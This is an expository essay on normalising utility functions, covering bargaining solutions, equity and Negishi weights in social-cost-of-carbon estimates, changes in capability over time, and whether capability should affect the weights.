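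People can therefore do better by caring less about what they cannot affect. One reader imagined a slug that thinks almost only about its own leaf and barely prefers a galaxy full of leaves. If the slug is even more self-centred than the republic, the slug's wishes can prevail, though the republic can never lose more than it could have gained. The reader warned that if everyone used this method, people would benefit from changing their own utility functions in this way.

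In the original 11-unit example, Ann could keep her whole unit by coming to value any gain beyond it only a fifth as much as before. Full control would then be worth a fifth as much to her, so mutual worth would multiply her function by a factor five times as large. A loss from her own unit would count five times as heavily, and the best total would leave her with 1 unit instead of 0.05.

This change would not affect the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both depend only on outcomes at or above the default, where dividing all of Ann's gains by five makes no difference.

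Lying is a problem for all three. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Armstrong calls an outcome admissible under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if both parties prefer it to the default. Under mutual worth, it need only have a higher total score than the default. He shows that someone who knows everybody's preferences can obtain any admissible outcome that doesn't involve a gamble. The liar claims to dislike every other admissible outcome so much that none remains admissible, with some adjustments to keep the scale the same. Armstrong extends the result to all bargaining solutions in a later post, *Lying in negotiations*. He concedes there that mutual worth is more vulnerable, because its admissible outcomes include some that leave one party worse off than under the default.

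### Losses and expected gains

The most direct objection to mutual worth is that it can leave someone worse off than if they had refused to deal. Armstrong accepted this but thought it would be rare. If the possible outcomes are scattered at random among those with a positive total score, the one with the highest total will probably benefit both parties. He also pointed out that nobody can lose more than the most they could have gained. Nobody can score above 1, and the total can't be below 0, so nobody can score below −1.

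A reader doubted that losses would be rare, because deals that only move resources around are usually much easier to find than deals that greatly benefit both sides. In the 11-unit example, Ann loses unless cooperation produces about 4.5 extra units, or 40% of what she and Bob started with.

Other normalised sums can produce losses too. Treutlein gives an example in which one player can give up 1 unit of utility to provide the other with 3, and gets nothing in return. The two players' utility functions have the same variance over the possible outcomes, so variance normalisation leaves their relative weights unchanged. The normalised sum is highest when the first player gives up the unit. Range normalisation gives the same result, since their ranges are also equal.

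Armstrong's main defence is that people should accept the risk of a loss if they don't yet know whom they will deal with. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same score, h, while mutual worth gives them x and y. Since mutual worth maximises the total, x + y is at least 2h. Someone equally likely to be in either position therefore expects (x + y)/2, which is at least h.

In the 20-unit example, Ann and Bob each score 0.43 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Under mutual worth they score 0.17 and 0.78, an average of 0.47. The same argument favours mutual worth over a version that allows only outcomes that leave neither party worse off than the default. That version would protect people from small losses in one position but deny them larger gains in the other.

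One reader objected that x and y are in different units, so their average may not measure anything a person cares about. A score of 1 stands for the gain from full control, which is much larger for someone in Ann's position than for someone in Bob's. Suppose you are equally likely to be in either position, and your utility is the square root of your holding in both. Your expected gain in utility is then

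- (1.48 + 0.56)/2 = 1.02 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and
- (0.58 + 1.02)/2 = 0.80 under mutual worth.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is better for you, although its average score is lower. With only 11 units to divide, mutual worth would give you an expected loss of 0.32, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would leave you no worse off.

Armstrong answered that someone with complicated values could face both a situation and its mirror image at the same scale. Suppose you can produce ten million different goods and meet someone who wants only one of them and offers only one other. The possible deals then depend on how each of you values those two goods, and your overall power may hardly matter. If such encounters are as likely to favour you as your partner at every scale, the average score is a reasonable guide. Armstrong admitted that a proper argument would need probabilities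 for the utility functions of unknown partners, which he did not supply.

Another reader showed that uncertainty about one's partner is not enough. Suppose Alice holds 10 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who holds 10.1, or Dave, who holds 0.1. All three have linear utility. Under mutual worth, Alice loses everything to Carol or takes everything from Dave. Her expected holding is

½ × 0 + ½ × 10.1 = 5.05,

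about half of what she started with. Armstrong agreed that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about potential partners' abilities and values. If Dave held 9.9 units, for example, Alice's expected holding would be 9.95, and she would lose almost nothing on average.

But another reader pointed out that most people have a rough idea of how their resources compare with those of the people they are likely to deal with. Someone who expects to meet mostly richer partners with linear utility would have good reason to reject mutual worth before meeting any of them.

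## Money as the common unit, and whose income sets it

A utility function's range depends on the best and worst outcomes that somebody could bring about, but most decisions involve much smaller changes. We could instead compare the utility each function assigns to one small change that matters under all of them, such as gaining a dollar.

### One dollar under every theory

In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post, a reader suggested rescaling each moral theory's utility function so that one more dollar has the same value under all of them. The aim was to stop far-fetched outcomes from influencing the weights.

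We divide each utility function by its slope at a wealth of m dollars, as Fleurbaey and Zuber propose doing at the poverty line. If u′(m) and v′(m) are the slopes of u and v at m, the weight of u relative to v is v′(m)/u′(m).

Armstrong replied that this slope is only a local property of the function, so two very similar functions can get very different multipliers. Suppose f rises by 1 for every dollar, and g does the same except between $1,000 and $1,002, where it rises by only 0.01 per dollar. The two functions never differ by more than 2 units, but for someone with exactly $1,000, g gets a hundred times the multiplier of f. If the rule instead used the total change in utility from $0 to $10,000, the multipliers would be almost equal.

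The answer to Armstrong was that a function's overall shape limits how strange its slope can be, especially if people can gamble. A 1% chance of $100 is worth 0.98 on g, while a certain dollar is worth only 0.01, so someone with this function could gamble to get past the flat stretch. It also seems reasonable to base a policy on small changes if those are what one usually decides about.

Another objection in the thread was that some theories place almost no value on a dollar, so equalising the value of a dollar across theories gives them enormous multipliers. One remedy is to replace the dollar with a small fraction of everything the person owns. A large multiplier may also do little harm, since a theory on which the person's resources can achieve nothing of value gives no reason to spend them.

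The rule still needs a reference person, because the value of a dollar depends on how many dollars someone already has. Let u be linear in wealth, so u(m) = m, and let v be logarithmic, so v(m) = ln m. The slope of u is always 1 and the slope of v is 1/m, so the weight of u relative to v is

(1/m)/1 = 1/m.

With a reference wealth of $1,000, the relative weight of the linear function u is 0.001. With $1 million, it is 0.000001. A gain of 1,000 in u therefore justifies a loss of up to 1 in v under the first reference, but only 0.001 under the second. If we normalise by ranges from $1 up to the reference person's wealth, rather than by slopes, the relative weights are 0.0069 and 0.000014. Switching to the richer person thus cuts u's relative weight by a factor of 1,000 with slopes and about 500 with ranges.

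### Less money, less weight

The proposer later conceded a more serious problem. Suppose the value of a theory's projects rises with the logarithm of the money spent on them. If we spend less on the theory, its next dollar becomes more valuable, so we must use a smaller multiplier to keep that dollar's value equal to the others'. The smaller multiplier then gives us a reason to spend even less. In the limit, the theory gets no money, although its next dollar would be infinitely valuable.

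For example, suppose someone has $100 to divide between two theories of this kind and believes the first to degree 60% and the second to degree 40%. They start with $50 for each. The slope of the logarithm at $50 is 1/50, so each function gets a multiplier of 50. The best division is proportional to degree of belief times multiplier, which gives $60 and $40. But at those amounts the multipliers are 60 and 40, so the best division becomes

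(0.6 × 60) : (0.4 × 40) = 36 : 16,

or about $69 and $31. The next round gives $77 and $23, and after ten rounds the second theory gets $1.70.

If the person found both theories equally likely, any initial split would stay the same. A split of $90 and $10 would give multipliers of 90 and 10, which would produce the same split again.

The proposer originally thought that a theory would lose weight as it gained money, which would have made the process self-correcting, but the effect runs the other way. After noticing the mistake, the proposer still thought the rule was sensible for learning what someone values, but not for moral uncertainty.

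### Equity weights

Governments already use money as a common unit. In a cost-benefit analysis, an official estimates how many dollars each person would pay to get a policy's good effects or avoid its bad ones, and adds up the results. The payments in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* are in utility, but these are in dollars, so their size depends on how much money people have.

Suppose Ann has $10,000 and Bob has $100,000, both have logarithmic utility, and a new park would add 0.01 to the utility of each. Ann would pay about $100 for it and Bob about $1,000. If every dollar counts equally, Bob's gain counts ten times as much as Ann's.

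The usual justification is that the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, point out that this compensation rarely happens. An alternative is to multiply each person's dollars by an equity weight,

w_i = (y_ref / y_i)^η,

where w_i is the weight on a dollar gained or lost by person or group i, y_i is their income and y_ref is the reference income. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 0, every weight is 1. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the reference income, and if η is 1.4, it counts 2.64 times as much.

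These weights multiply amounts of money, whereas the weights in earlier sections multiply utility functions. The formula assumes that everyone has the same utility function of income, with a slope proportional to y^(−η). It divides the value of a dollar to person i by its value to someone with the reference income. Equity weights therefore rely on an assumption about how Ann's gains compare with Bob's, which the other normalisations are designed to avoid.

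The choice of η is partly a moral one. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, accept that people's attitudes to risk are evidence of how fast money loses value for them as they get richer, but see no logical reason why society's aversion to inequality should have the same value. One could also infer η from taxes or foreign aid, but a country's tax code may itself be unfair.

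### When the reference income matters

Multiplying y_ref by k multiplies every equity weight by k^η. If η is 1.4, for example, a reference income five times higher makes every weight 5^1.4, or about 9.5, times larger. Because every weight changes by the same factor, the choice of reference income cannot change the ranking of options if we have weighted all their costs and benefits.

The dollar rule for moral theories behaved differently because the linear and logarithmic functions have different shapes, and we measured both at the reference person's wealth. With equity weights, everyone's function has the same shape, and we measure each person at their own income. The reference income only converts the total back into dollars.

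Problems arise when an official weights some amounts but not others. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent $100,000 of damage to people with incomes of $10,000, and taxpayers with incomes of $50,000 would pay $400,000 for it.

| Reference income | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Unweighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $952,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $42,000 | $400,000 |

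If we weight both the benefit and the cost, the benefit is 2.4 times the cost under either reference, and the barrier should go ahead. If we leave the cost unweighted, the barrier passes with the richer reference and fails with the poorer one. Leaving the cost unweighted happens to give the right result in the first row because the people who pay have exactly the reference income.

Anthoff and colleagues recommend using the income of whoever is carrying out the analysis, so that a country can compare weighted climate damages directly with its own costs without weighting those costs too. In effect, the country values other people's losses as if they had fallen on itself. Leaving the costs unweighted becomes less accurate if they fall mainly on people much richer or poorer than the country's average.

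### Estimates of the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials use it to decide whether cutting emissions is worth the cost. Because the harm falls on people around the world with very different incomes, the estimate can depend heavily on whose income is used as the reference.

Anthoff and colleagues calculated this harm with FUND, a model of the climate and the economies of the world's regions, under five scenarios for population and economic growth. Their estimates differed by roughly a factor of 100 depending on which region's income they used as the reference. The choice of region changes only the unit, not the underlying damage.

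Whether to use equity weights at all is a more substantive choice. It could even change the sign of the estimates, which is possible only if some regions gain from warming while others lose. The weights then determine whether the gains or the losses are larger.

In *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), Anthoff and Emmerling used the FUND and RICE models and separated kinds of inequality aversion that earlier work had combined. Weighting raised the social cost of carbon from the perspective of rich regions and lowered it from that of poor ones. Their central estimate for the United States was 2.5 times the unweighted figure, a smaller effect than earlier studies had found.

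Prest and colleagues found a much larger effect when they followed the US government's 2023 guidance. They used a newer model, GIVE, gave each country one weight, and took the median American income as the reference. With η at 1.4 and future well-being discounted at 0.1% a year, they estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at more than $1,300, compared with the official unweighted estimate of $190. Equity weights raised the cost nearly eightfold relative to an unweighted estimate with the same discounting assumptions.

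The factor is so large because the median American is richer than over 90% of the world's people, so the harm to almost everyone gets a weight above 1. For a regulation that affects only Americans, about half the weights would be above 1 and half below, so their effects would partly offset each other. If the reference person had a fifth of the median American income, the $1,300 would shrink to about $140, which is less than the unweighted $190. Every weighted cost would shrink by the same factor, so the lower figure wouldn't mean that climate change does less harm.

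The results also depend strongly on η. Values between 1 and 1.5 raise the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 4 to 10, and a value of 2 raises it by a factor of more than 25. But a higher η also gives less weight to damage to future people, who will probably be richer. As η rises from zero, the weighted social cost of carbon therefore falls at first, then rises as the differences between countries become more important.

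Whose income sets the unit is a separate question from whose losses count. According to Prest and colleagues, the social cost of carbon can change about tenfold if a government counts foreigners' losses dollar for dollar instead of ignoring them. Switching from dollar-for-dollar counting to equity weights can matter about as much.

A country's average income doesn't reflect inequality within the country. Suppose half of its people earn $5,000 and half earn $15,000. With a reference income of $50,000 and η at 1.4, each dollar of damage gets a weight of 9.5 at the average income of $10,000. If the two halves lose equal amounts and we weight their losses separately, the weights are 25.1 and 5.4, which average 15.3, so the same damage counts 60% more. Anthoff and colleagues found that using national instead of regional figures could more than double their estimates.

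### The 2023 US guidance

The income weights that Prest and colleagues used came from Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 version made equity weights optional for agencies and suggested 1.4 for η. Agencies that used them had to apply them to all costs and benefits, which rules out the mistake in the flood barrier example.

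The US government has since withdrawn this version, in January 2025 according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) by Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. In April 2025 the office's director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). The policy debate continues, with the Washington Center for Equitable Growth defending equity weights as a way to count everyone's welfare equally (*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective*, 2025).

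### Negishi weights

Several well-known climate models use Negishi weights, which do the opposite of equity weights. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that we can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, if we choose the weights so that everyone stays within their budget. Each person's weight is then inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar to them. Since an extra dollar is worth less to the rich, they get larger weights.

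This rule gives a dollar the same value under every utility function, measured at the holder's own wealth. In the earlier example, Ann held 1 unit of a resource and Bob held 10, with utilities ½√a and √b. The slopes at those holdings are 0.25 and 0.158, so dividing each function by its slope gives Ann's a weight of 0.158/0.25 = 0.63 relative to Bob's. The weighted sum is then highest at their starting holdings, whereas dividing by the range of what each could do alone made them exchange holdings.

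Negishi weights appealed to climate modellers partly because they remove the reason for transfers. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that with equal weights, a model's optimal policy would include large transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which modellers considered politically unrealistic. Negishi weights also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total monetary cost.

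Critics object that the models treat the welfare of rich people as more important. They also find the models inconsistent, because an extra dollar counts for less to richer people in comparisons between generations, but this effect is cancelled out in comparisons between countries. The main defence is that the weights only simulate a market and have no moral meaning. The economist William Nordhaus, who helped to build RICE, said that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, such a maximisation is "purely algorithmic". But if the weights only simulate a market, we need a further argument that the world should adopt the resulting carbon price.

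Lang suggests separating questions of value from questions of feasibility. If governments won't make transfers, a modeller can exclude transfers from the available policies and still give everyone's utility the same weight. Equal weights could then lead to a higher or lower carbon price than Negishi weights, depending on who suffers from climate change and who pays to prevent it. Equal weights lead to a higher price exactly when poorer countries would prefer a higher worldwide price than richer countries would.

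Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights work like "one dollar, one vote", and equal weights work approximately like "one person, one vote". Suppose a billion people with incomes of $50,000 would prefer a carbon price of $40, and five billion with incomes of $5,000 would prefer $100. The rich group has two thirds of the income, so averaging the preferred prices by income gives $60, while averaging them by population gives $90.

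Lang compared equal weights with Negishi weights in RICE. With a single global price, equal weights raised the 2025 carbon price by about 15%, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damages from additional emissions and the fastest population growth. Africa would prefer a price more than twice as high as the United States would. When prices could differ between regions, equal weights led to higher prices in rich countries and lower ones in poor countries, and total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

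Lang's increase of 15% is much smaller than the factor of 8 that Prest and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Prest and colleagues weighted only the damages and expressed them in the dollars of a median American. Lang also weighted the costs of cutting emissions, many of which fall on poor people too.

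## When capabilities change over time

Incomes and other abilities that can set a scale change from year to year. A conservationist who can plant 1 hectare this spring may own heavy machinery by next spring and be able to plant much more. A reference therefore has to specify the date at which a person's abilities are taken, as well as the person.

### One day and ten years

In the January 2019 discussion of range normalisation, the proposer gave an extreme example with two values, u and v. Within the next day, u will settle at either 0 or 1, and after that nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The other value, v, becomes 1 if the person performs the same act every day for ten years, and otherwise stays at 0.

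Suppose the person can settle u either way and is sure to complete the ten years if they try. Today both ranges are 1, so the weight of u relative to v is also 1. Two days from now, the range of u is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the person has performed the act every day so far, the range of v is still 1, and the relative weight of u is at least

1/(2 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5 billion.

If the ten years had to start today and the person has already missed a day, v has a range of zero and drops out.

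The new weight can't change what happened to u on the first day, but it magnifies the small part of u still at stake. Suppose that next week the person will be able to move u from the bottom of its remaining range to the top, but doing so would lower their chance of completing the ten years by 10 percentage points. On today's weights, they would gain 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and lose 0.1, so they should refuse. If they normalise again next week, they would gain 1 and lose 0.1, so they should accept.

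The person can foresee this today. They would pay a little now to cancel the opportunity and a little next week to get it back, which would leave them where they started, minus both payments.

### Predictable regret

One reader asked whether we should keep redoing the normalisation, fix the weights now, or normalise while pretending to know less than we do. The proposer agreed that the process is inconsistent over time and concluded that we should normalise only once. This avoids the double payment, because the weights never change. But the reader objected that we would almost certainly regret this, which strongly suggested a flaw in the method.

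The proposer replied that this isn't quite regret in the usual sense. Someone who regrets buying a car usually judges the purchase by values they had all along. Here the person still holds both values and disagrees with their earlier self only about how to trade one for the other. The difference is real, but the problem remains because the rate at which they trade the values determines what they do.

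The proposer also argued that every normalisation based on differences in future expected value has this feature. The other measures of spread do have it. Once nothing can move u by more than 10⁻¹⁰, its standard deviation and mean-max gap are also tiny, so dividing by either would give u an enormous multiplier.

But this defends range normalisation only against those rivals. If predictable regret is a fault, it is an objection to them as well as to range normalisation, and some other alternatives don't have it. Harsanyi's direct judgements about who would enjoy something more, for example, don't depend on what anyone can still achieve.

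How much this matters depends on the purpose of the normalisation. If it is meant to measure how strongly the person cares about u and v, the example shows that it fails, because a person's feelings need not change by a factor of 5 billion in two days. If there is no true comparison and the person just needs some scale, an arbitrary date may be acceptable.

### How each reference changes

Under own reference, the weights change with the holder's health, wealth and learning. With the woodland functions u(k) = k and v(k) = k/(k + 1), a villager who can plant 1 hectare gives u a relative weight of 0.5. If illness reduces the area they can plant to 0.1 hectares, the weight rises to 0.91. If the villager recovers and buys a machine that can plant 91 hectares, it falls to 0.011.

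When the utility functions belong to two people, the date of normalisation also affects whose wishes prevail. Suppose Ann and Bob can each change their own utility by 10 units. If Ann trains as an engineer and can then change hers by 20, her weight halves relative to Bob's. She would want to normalise before she qualifies, and Bob would want to wait until afterwards.

One person's illness or training hardly affects the median of a large population, but the most capable person's abilities grow with technology. If the largest area that any villager can plant doubles every decade, the relative weight of u roughly halves every decade. After a century it has fallen from 0.011 to about 0.00001, even though the conservationist cares about woodland as much as before.

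Abilities can also jump, as in the proposer's case of someone about to program an AI, whose range is enormous. The proposer pictured the AI asking, for each value, whether to maximise it, so that the range is the gap between the results of answering yes and no. Let one unit again be an ordinary person's share of the universe, and suppose the AI would control all 8 billion units. With the same functions, the weights are as follows:

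| Person's prospects | Range of u | Range of v | Relative weight of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary share | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| A 1% chance of programming the AI | 80 million | 0.505 | 1 in 160 million |
| Certain to program the AI | 8 billion | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

Most of the change comes with the first 1%, long before the person has the job.

### A fixed prior over options

Variance normalisation needs probabilities for the options a decision-maker will face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes these from the decision-maker's fundamental prior (their beliefs before any evidence), which stays the same for life. It does not use their current beliefs because those change with every decision and every piece of news.

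MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered the reply that we needn't worry if one person's weights change between decisions, since people with different priors already get different weights. They answered that changing weights cause problems of dynamic choice. Someone might have to choose A while knowing that they would then wish they had chosen B, because choosing A changes the probabilities and hence the weights. Two people with different priors don't face this problem, since neither is bound by the other's plan.

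With a fixed prior, the weights of u and v in the ten-year example are the same today, in two days and in nine years. But the person must ignore what they have learned about their own abilities. Wei Dai's problem from the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* therefore remains, since someone who learns that the universe is small must still use a scale made partly for a large one. The weights also no longer reflect capability in the ordinary sense, since a billionaire and a beggar with the same prior would get the same weights.

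It is also hard to know what someone believed before seeing any evidence, and when combining different people's preferences, we would have to decide whose prior to use. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that combining preferences already requires a single set of probabilities. They cite John Broome's point that if people have coherent preferences but disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't both be coherent and satisfy the Pareto condition. So a fixed prior creates no additional problem of this kind, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities.

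### Broad and narrow normalisation

Normalising afresh every day is a form of narrow normalisation. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord borrow the terms "narrow" and "broad" from Amartya Sen. A narrow method rescales the functions for each decision, using only the options available in it, while a broad method uses one scale for all decisions. The broad method they prefer takes the expected range or variance over every set of options the person might face, with probabilities from the fundamental prior.

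They prove that narrow methods can lead to preferences that run in a circle. Suppose someone divides their belief among three theories, which score three options as follows:

| Theory | Degree of belief | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method gives the same scores on a suitable scale: 1 for the option a theory ranks higher and 0 for the other. The decision becomes a vote weighted by degrees of belief. Theories R and T rank B above A, so B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3. R and S rank C above B, so C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3. S and T rank A above C, so A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone who met these choices one after another could pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the option they started with.

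A broad method avoids the circle. If the three choices are equally likely, each theory's expected range is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3, so all three get the same multiplier. Weighting the original scores by the degrees of belief gives 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C ranks first, B second and A third.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard the circle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though perhaps not a decisive one. They give more weight to the objection that narrow methods erase differences in stakes between decisions. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on a Kantian theory, but a narrow method treats the stakes as equal for both. In the ten-year example, it treats the last ten-billionths of u as equal in stakes to the whole of v.

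A broad method is much harder to use. To weigh one lie, the person must know roughly where it falls, on each theory, among all the options they might ever have faced. The paper presents its method as a criterion of what is correct and treats finding a rule people can follow as a separate task. That is reasonable in moral philosophy, but it offers little help to a town council that normalises because it has to pick a budget.

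The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested normalising over all conceivable options instead, which avoids having to forecast which choices will arise. The paper's objection is that, on many theories, an option's value depends on what else is available, so the option has no single value to use in the normalisation.

### An idealised earlier moment

We could also use the weights that would have applied earlier, before people knew what they would be able to do. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two situations Ann and Bob face. In each, they can choose an outcome that favours Ann, one that favours Bob, or a compromise.

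| Coin | Favours Ann | Favours Bob | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 6, Bob 0.6 |
| Tails | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 | Ann 0.6, Bob 6 |

If they range-normalise after the toss, the compromise scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and wins whichever way the coin lands, so before the toss each expects (6 + 0.6)/2 = 3.3. If they normalise before the toss, both have an expected range of 5.5 and get equal weights. They then choose Ann's favourite on heads and Bob's on tails. Each expects 5, so both are better off in expectation if they normalise before the toss.

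Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. Linearity means, roughly, that choosing before the uncertainty resolves gives people the same expected utilities as choosing afterwards. A weighted sum meets this condition if its weights stay the same whatever options turn up. Range normalisation changes the weights with the options, which is why the date of the choice matters to Ann and Bob.

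A weakened version of linearity does allow range-based weights. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* (2018) replaces Nash's independence condition with such a condition and derives relative utilitarianism. It also claims that, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, this rule is efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. But as the coin toss shows, this advantage can disappear if the parties remeasure their ranges after the lottery.

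In the 2019 discussion, the proposer objected that choosing an idealised moment just means picking another date, or an imaginary one. Someone must also decide what people would have known then, and the weights depend on that decision. If Ann and Bob know the coin is fair, they get equal weights. If they know it lands heads 90% of the time, their expected ranges are 9.1 and 1.9, and Bob gets 4.8 times Ann's weight.

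### Postponing the decision

A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested leaving most of the aggregation to the future. For now, someone torn between two theories could use half their resources as each theory recommends, much as an organisation of people with different values might. They could still adopt a better method later, and in the meantime could judge today's methods by how well those methods work.

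The reader who objected to predictable regret also preferred to keep options open, and thought normalisation might be a second-best choice for someone pressed by time or competition. That reader hoped we might eventually discover our true values and not need to normalise. The proposer was convinced that there are no true values to discover, because different assumptions yield different values and we have no principled way to choose among them.

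People who wait may still want an interim agreement, in case they never reach a final one. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, asked when such an agreement can protect everyone without affecting the final result. Suppose Ann and Bob get nothing if they fail to agree, and can divide 10 units of utility between them. A new technology may arrive that would double whatever Ann gets from her share. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an interim agreement that becomes the new default has these effects:

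| Interim agreement | Final result without the technology | Final result with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 10, Bob 5 |
| Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 9, Bob 5.5 |
| Ann 4, Bob 2 | Ann 6, Bob 4 | Ann 10, Bob 5 |

The interim agreement leaves the result unchanged without the technology only if it gives Ann and Bob equal amounts, and with the technology only if it gives Ann twice as much as Bob. No agreement that benefits both people can meet both conditions, so one of them will always have a reason to resist.

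Rachmilevitch proved that, given three mild conditions, only proportional solutions always allow a harmless interim agreement. These solutions keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. With a ratio of one to one, Ann and Bob get 5 each without the technology and 6.7 each with it, and an interim agreement that gives them 2 each changes neither result.

Ehud Kalai had derived the same solutions in 1977 from the requirement that people can settle a smaller problem first and use the result as the default for a larger one. In *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021), Rachmilevitch combined a weaker form of this requirement with other standard conditions and found that only two solutions satisfy them all. One gives everyone equal gains, and the other maximises the sum of utilities while leaving nobody below the default.

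All of these solutions take the exchange rate between Ann's and Bob's utilities as given, but normalisation was supposed to supply that rate. Ann and Bob can therefore safely postpone the rest of their agreement only if they have already set the rate.

Waiting also favours some values over others. Using half of the resources according to each theory is itself a way of weighting the theories, and it forgoes any trades between them. Some decisions also can't wait. In the ten-year example, someone who puts off the comparison for two days can still maximise v, but by then u is already fixed at 0 or 1.

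## Should a person's capability affect the weights?

Under own reference, a conservationist who buys a machine this year will weigh the same values differently next year. Two people who differ only in capability can also weigh the same values differently. The reader in the January 2019 discussion of range normalisation objected that an AI should not obtain different values from two such people. That discussion was in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which describes how an AI might combine one person's conflicting values.

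### Two sisters

Suppose two sisters, Cora and Dina, hold the same two values about woodland, u(k) = k and v(k) = k/(k + 1), with equal conviction. Cora can plant 1 hectare. Dina owns heavy machinery and can plant 91. When they die, each leaves the same amount of money to a trustee, who must spend it according to her values. Under own reference, the weight of u relative to v is 0.5 for Cora and 0.011 for Dina. If a project would add 1 to u and take 0.2 from v, the trustee should therefore accept it on Cora's behalf and refuse it on Dina's.

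We can set out the reader's objection as an argument:

1. The values we attribute to a person should depend only on what they value and how strongly they value it.
2. A person's capability is neither of these.
3. Under own reference, a difference in capability alone can change the weights.
4. So own reference is the wrong way to set the weights.

The first premise is plausible if the weights describe a person, but less so if they only supply a procedure for reaching a decision. Club members could agree to scale their votes by what each can do, without claiming that this reflects how much anyone cares. But the trustee is trying to find out what each sister would have wanted, so this exception doesn't apply.

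There may also be no fact about how much Cora values a unit of u compared with a unit of v. In Armstrong's post, the strength of each preference is a separate number, and normalisation supplies the unit that this number multiplies. If Cora says that she cares equally about both values, there may be nothing else in her mind that determines the unit. Something other than her values then has to determine it, but the first premise seems to rule out every candidate. We can avoid this by weakening the premise to require only that two people with the same values get the same weights, whatever determines the unit, and the argument against own reference still works with this weaker premise.

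There is one exception, because people may have preferences about normalisation itself, as Armstrong points out. If both sisters wanted their own abilities to set the scale, giving them different weights would respect both their wishes.

People's abilities can influence what they care about. Dina may have come to love forests because she could plant them. This doesn't undermine the second premise, because the argument compares people who have the same values, however they acquired them. A value can also refer to its holder's abilities. Someone who wants to plant half of what she can would be satisfied with half a hectare if she had Cora's abilities and 45.5 hectares if she had Dina's. Her capability then affects which outcomes she prefers, so it belongs in her utility function, and this gives us no reason to count it again in the weight.

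The third premise fails for pairs of functions whose ranges grow by the same factor as a person becomes more capable. This exception doesn't apply when the functions belong to different people, because making one person more capable widens only that person's range.

### What is at stake

Armstrong replied that the range should count the full effect of a person switching from opposing a value to maximising it, an effect that is larger for more capable people. His post explains the worry behind this, which is that even a slight preference for a function can outweigh everything else if the function's value varies enormously between the available choices.

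This is a reason to consider the abilities of whoever will act on the sum, who may not be the person who holds the values. The trustee can do as much for one sister as for the other, so the same amount is at stake in both cases, and Armstrong's reasoning supports giving them the same weights. Considering the actor's abilities also fits his example of someone about to program an AI, since the AI would do most of the acting. Two programmers of unequal talent would have almost the same ranges if both were certain to produce the same AI.

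It is still doubtful that we should equalise the stakes when people act on their own values. Suppose a surgeon and an office clerk each have two values, one counting the people whose sight they restore and the other counting the days they keep their office tidy. Over a career, either could have up to 10,000 tidy days. The surgeon could restore the sight of 10,000 people, while the clerk could restore the sight of 100 by giving to charity.

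If the surgeon and the clerk both normalise by range and give their two values equal strength, the surgeon will treat restoring one person's sight as worth 1 tidy day, and the clerk will treat it as worth 100. If both instead give sight a thousand times the strength of tidiness, because it matters far more to them, the figures become 1,000 and 100,000 days. The surgeon, who is better able to cure blindness, still values each cure at a hundredth of the clerk's figure.

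If cures and tidy days had a fixed exchange rate, each operation would add to the sum, so the surgeon's skill would count. Range normalisation instead divides by the full effect of her skill. This may suit someone who wants every value to have equal influence in a person's life, but it is hard to defend as a way of giving large stakes the weight they deserve.

### A stranger moves in

If the typical, average or most capable villager sets the scale for everyone, Cora and Dina get the same weights, but those weights depend on who else lives in the village.

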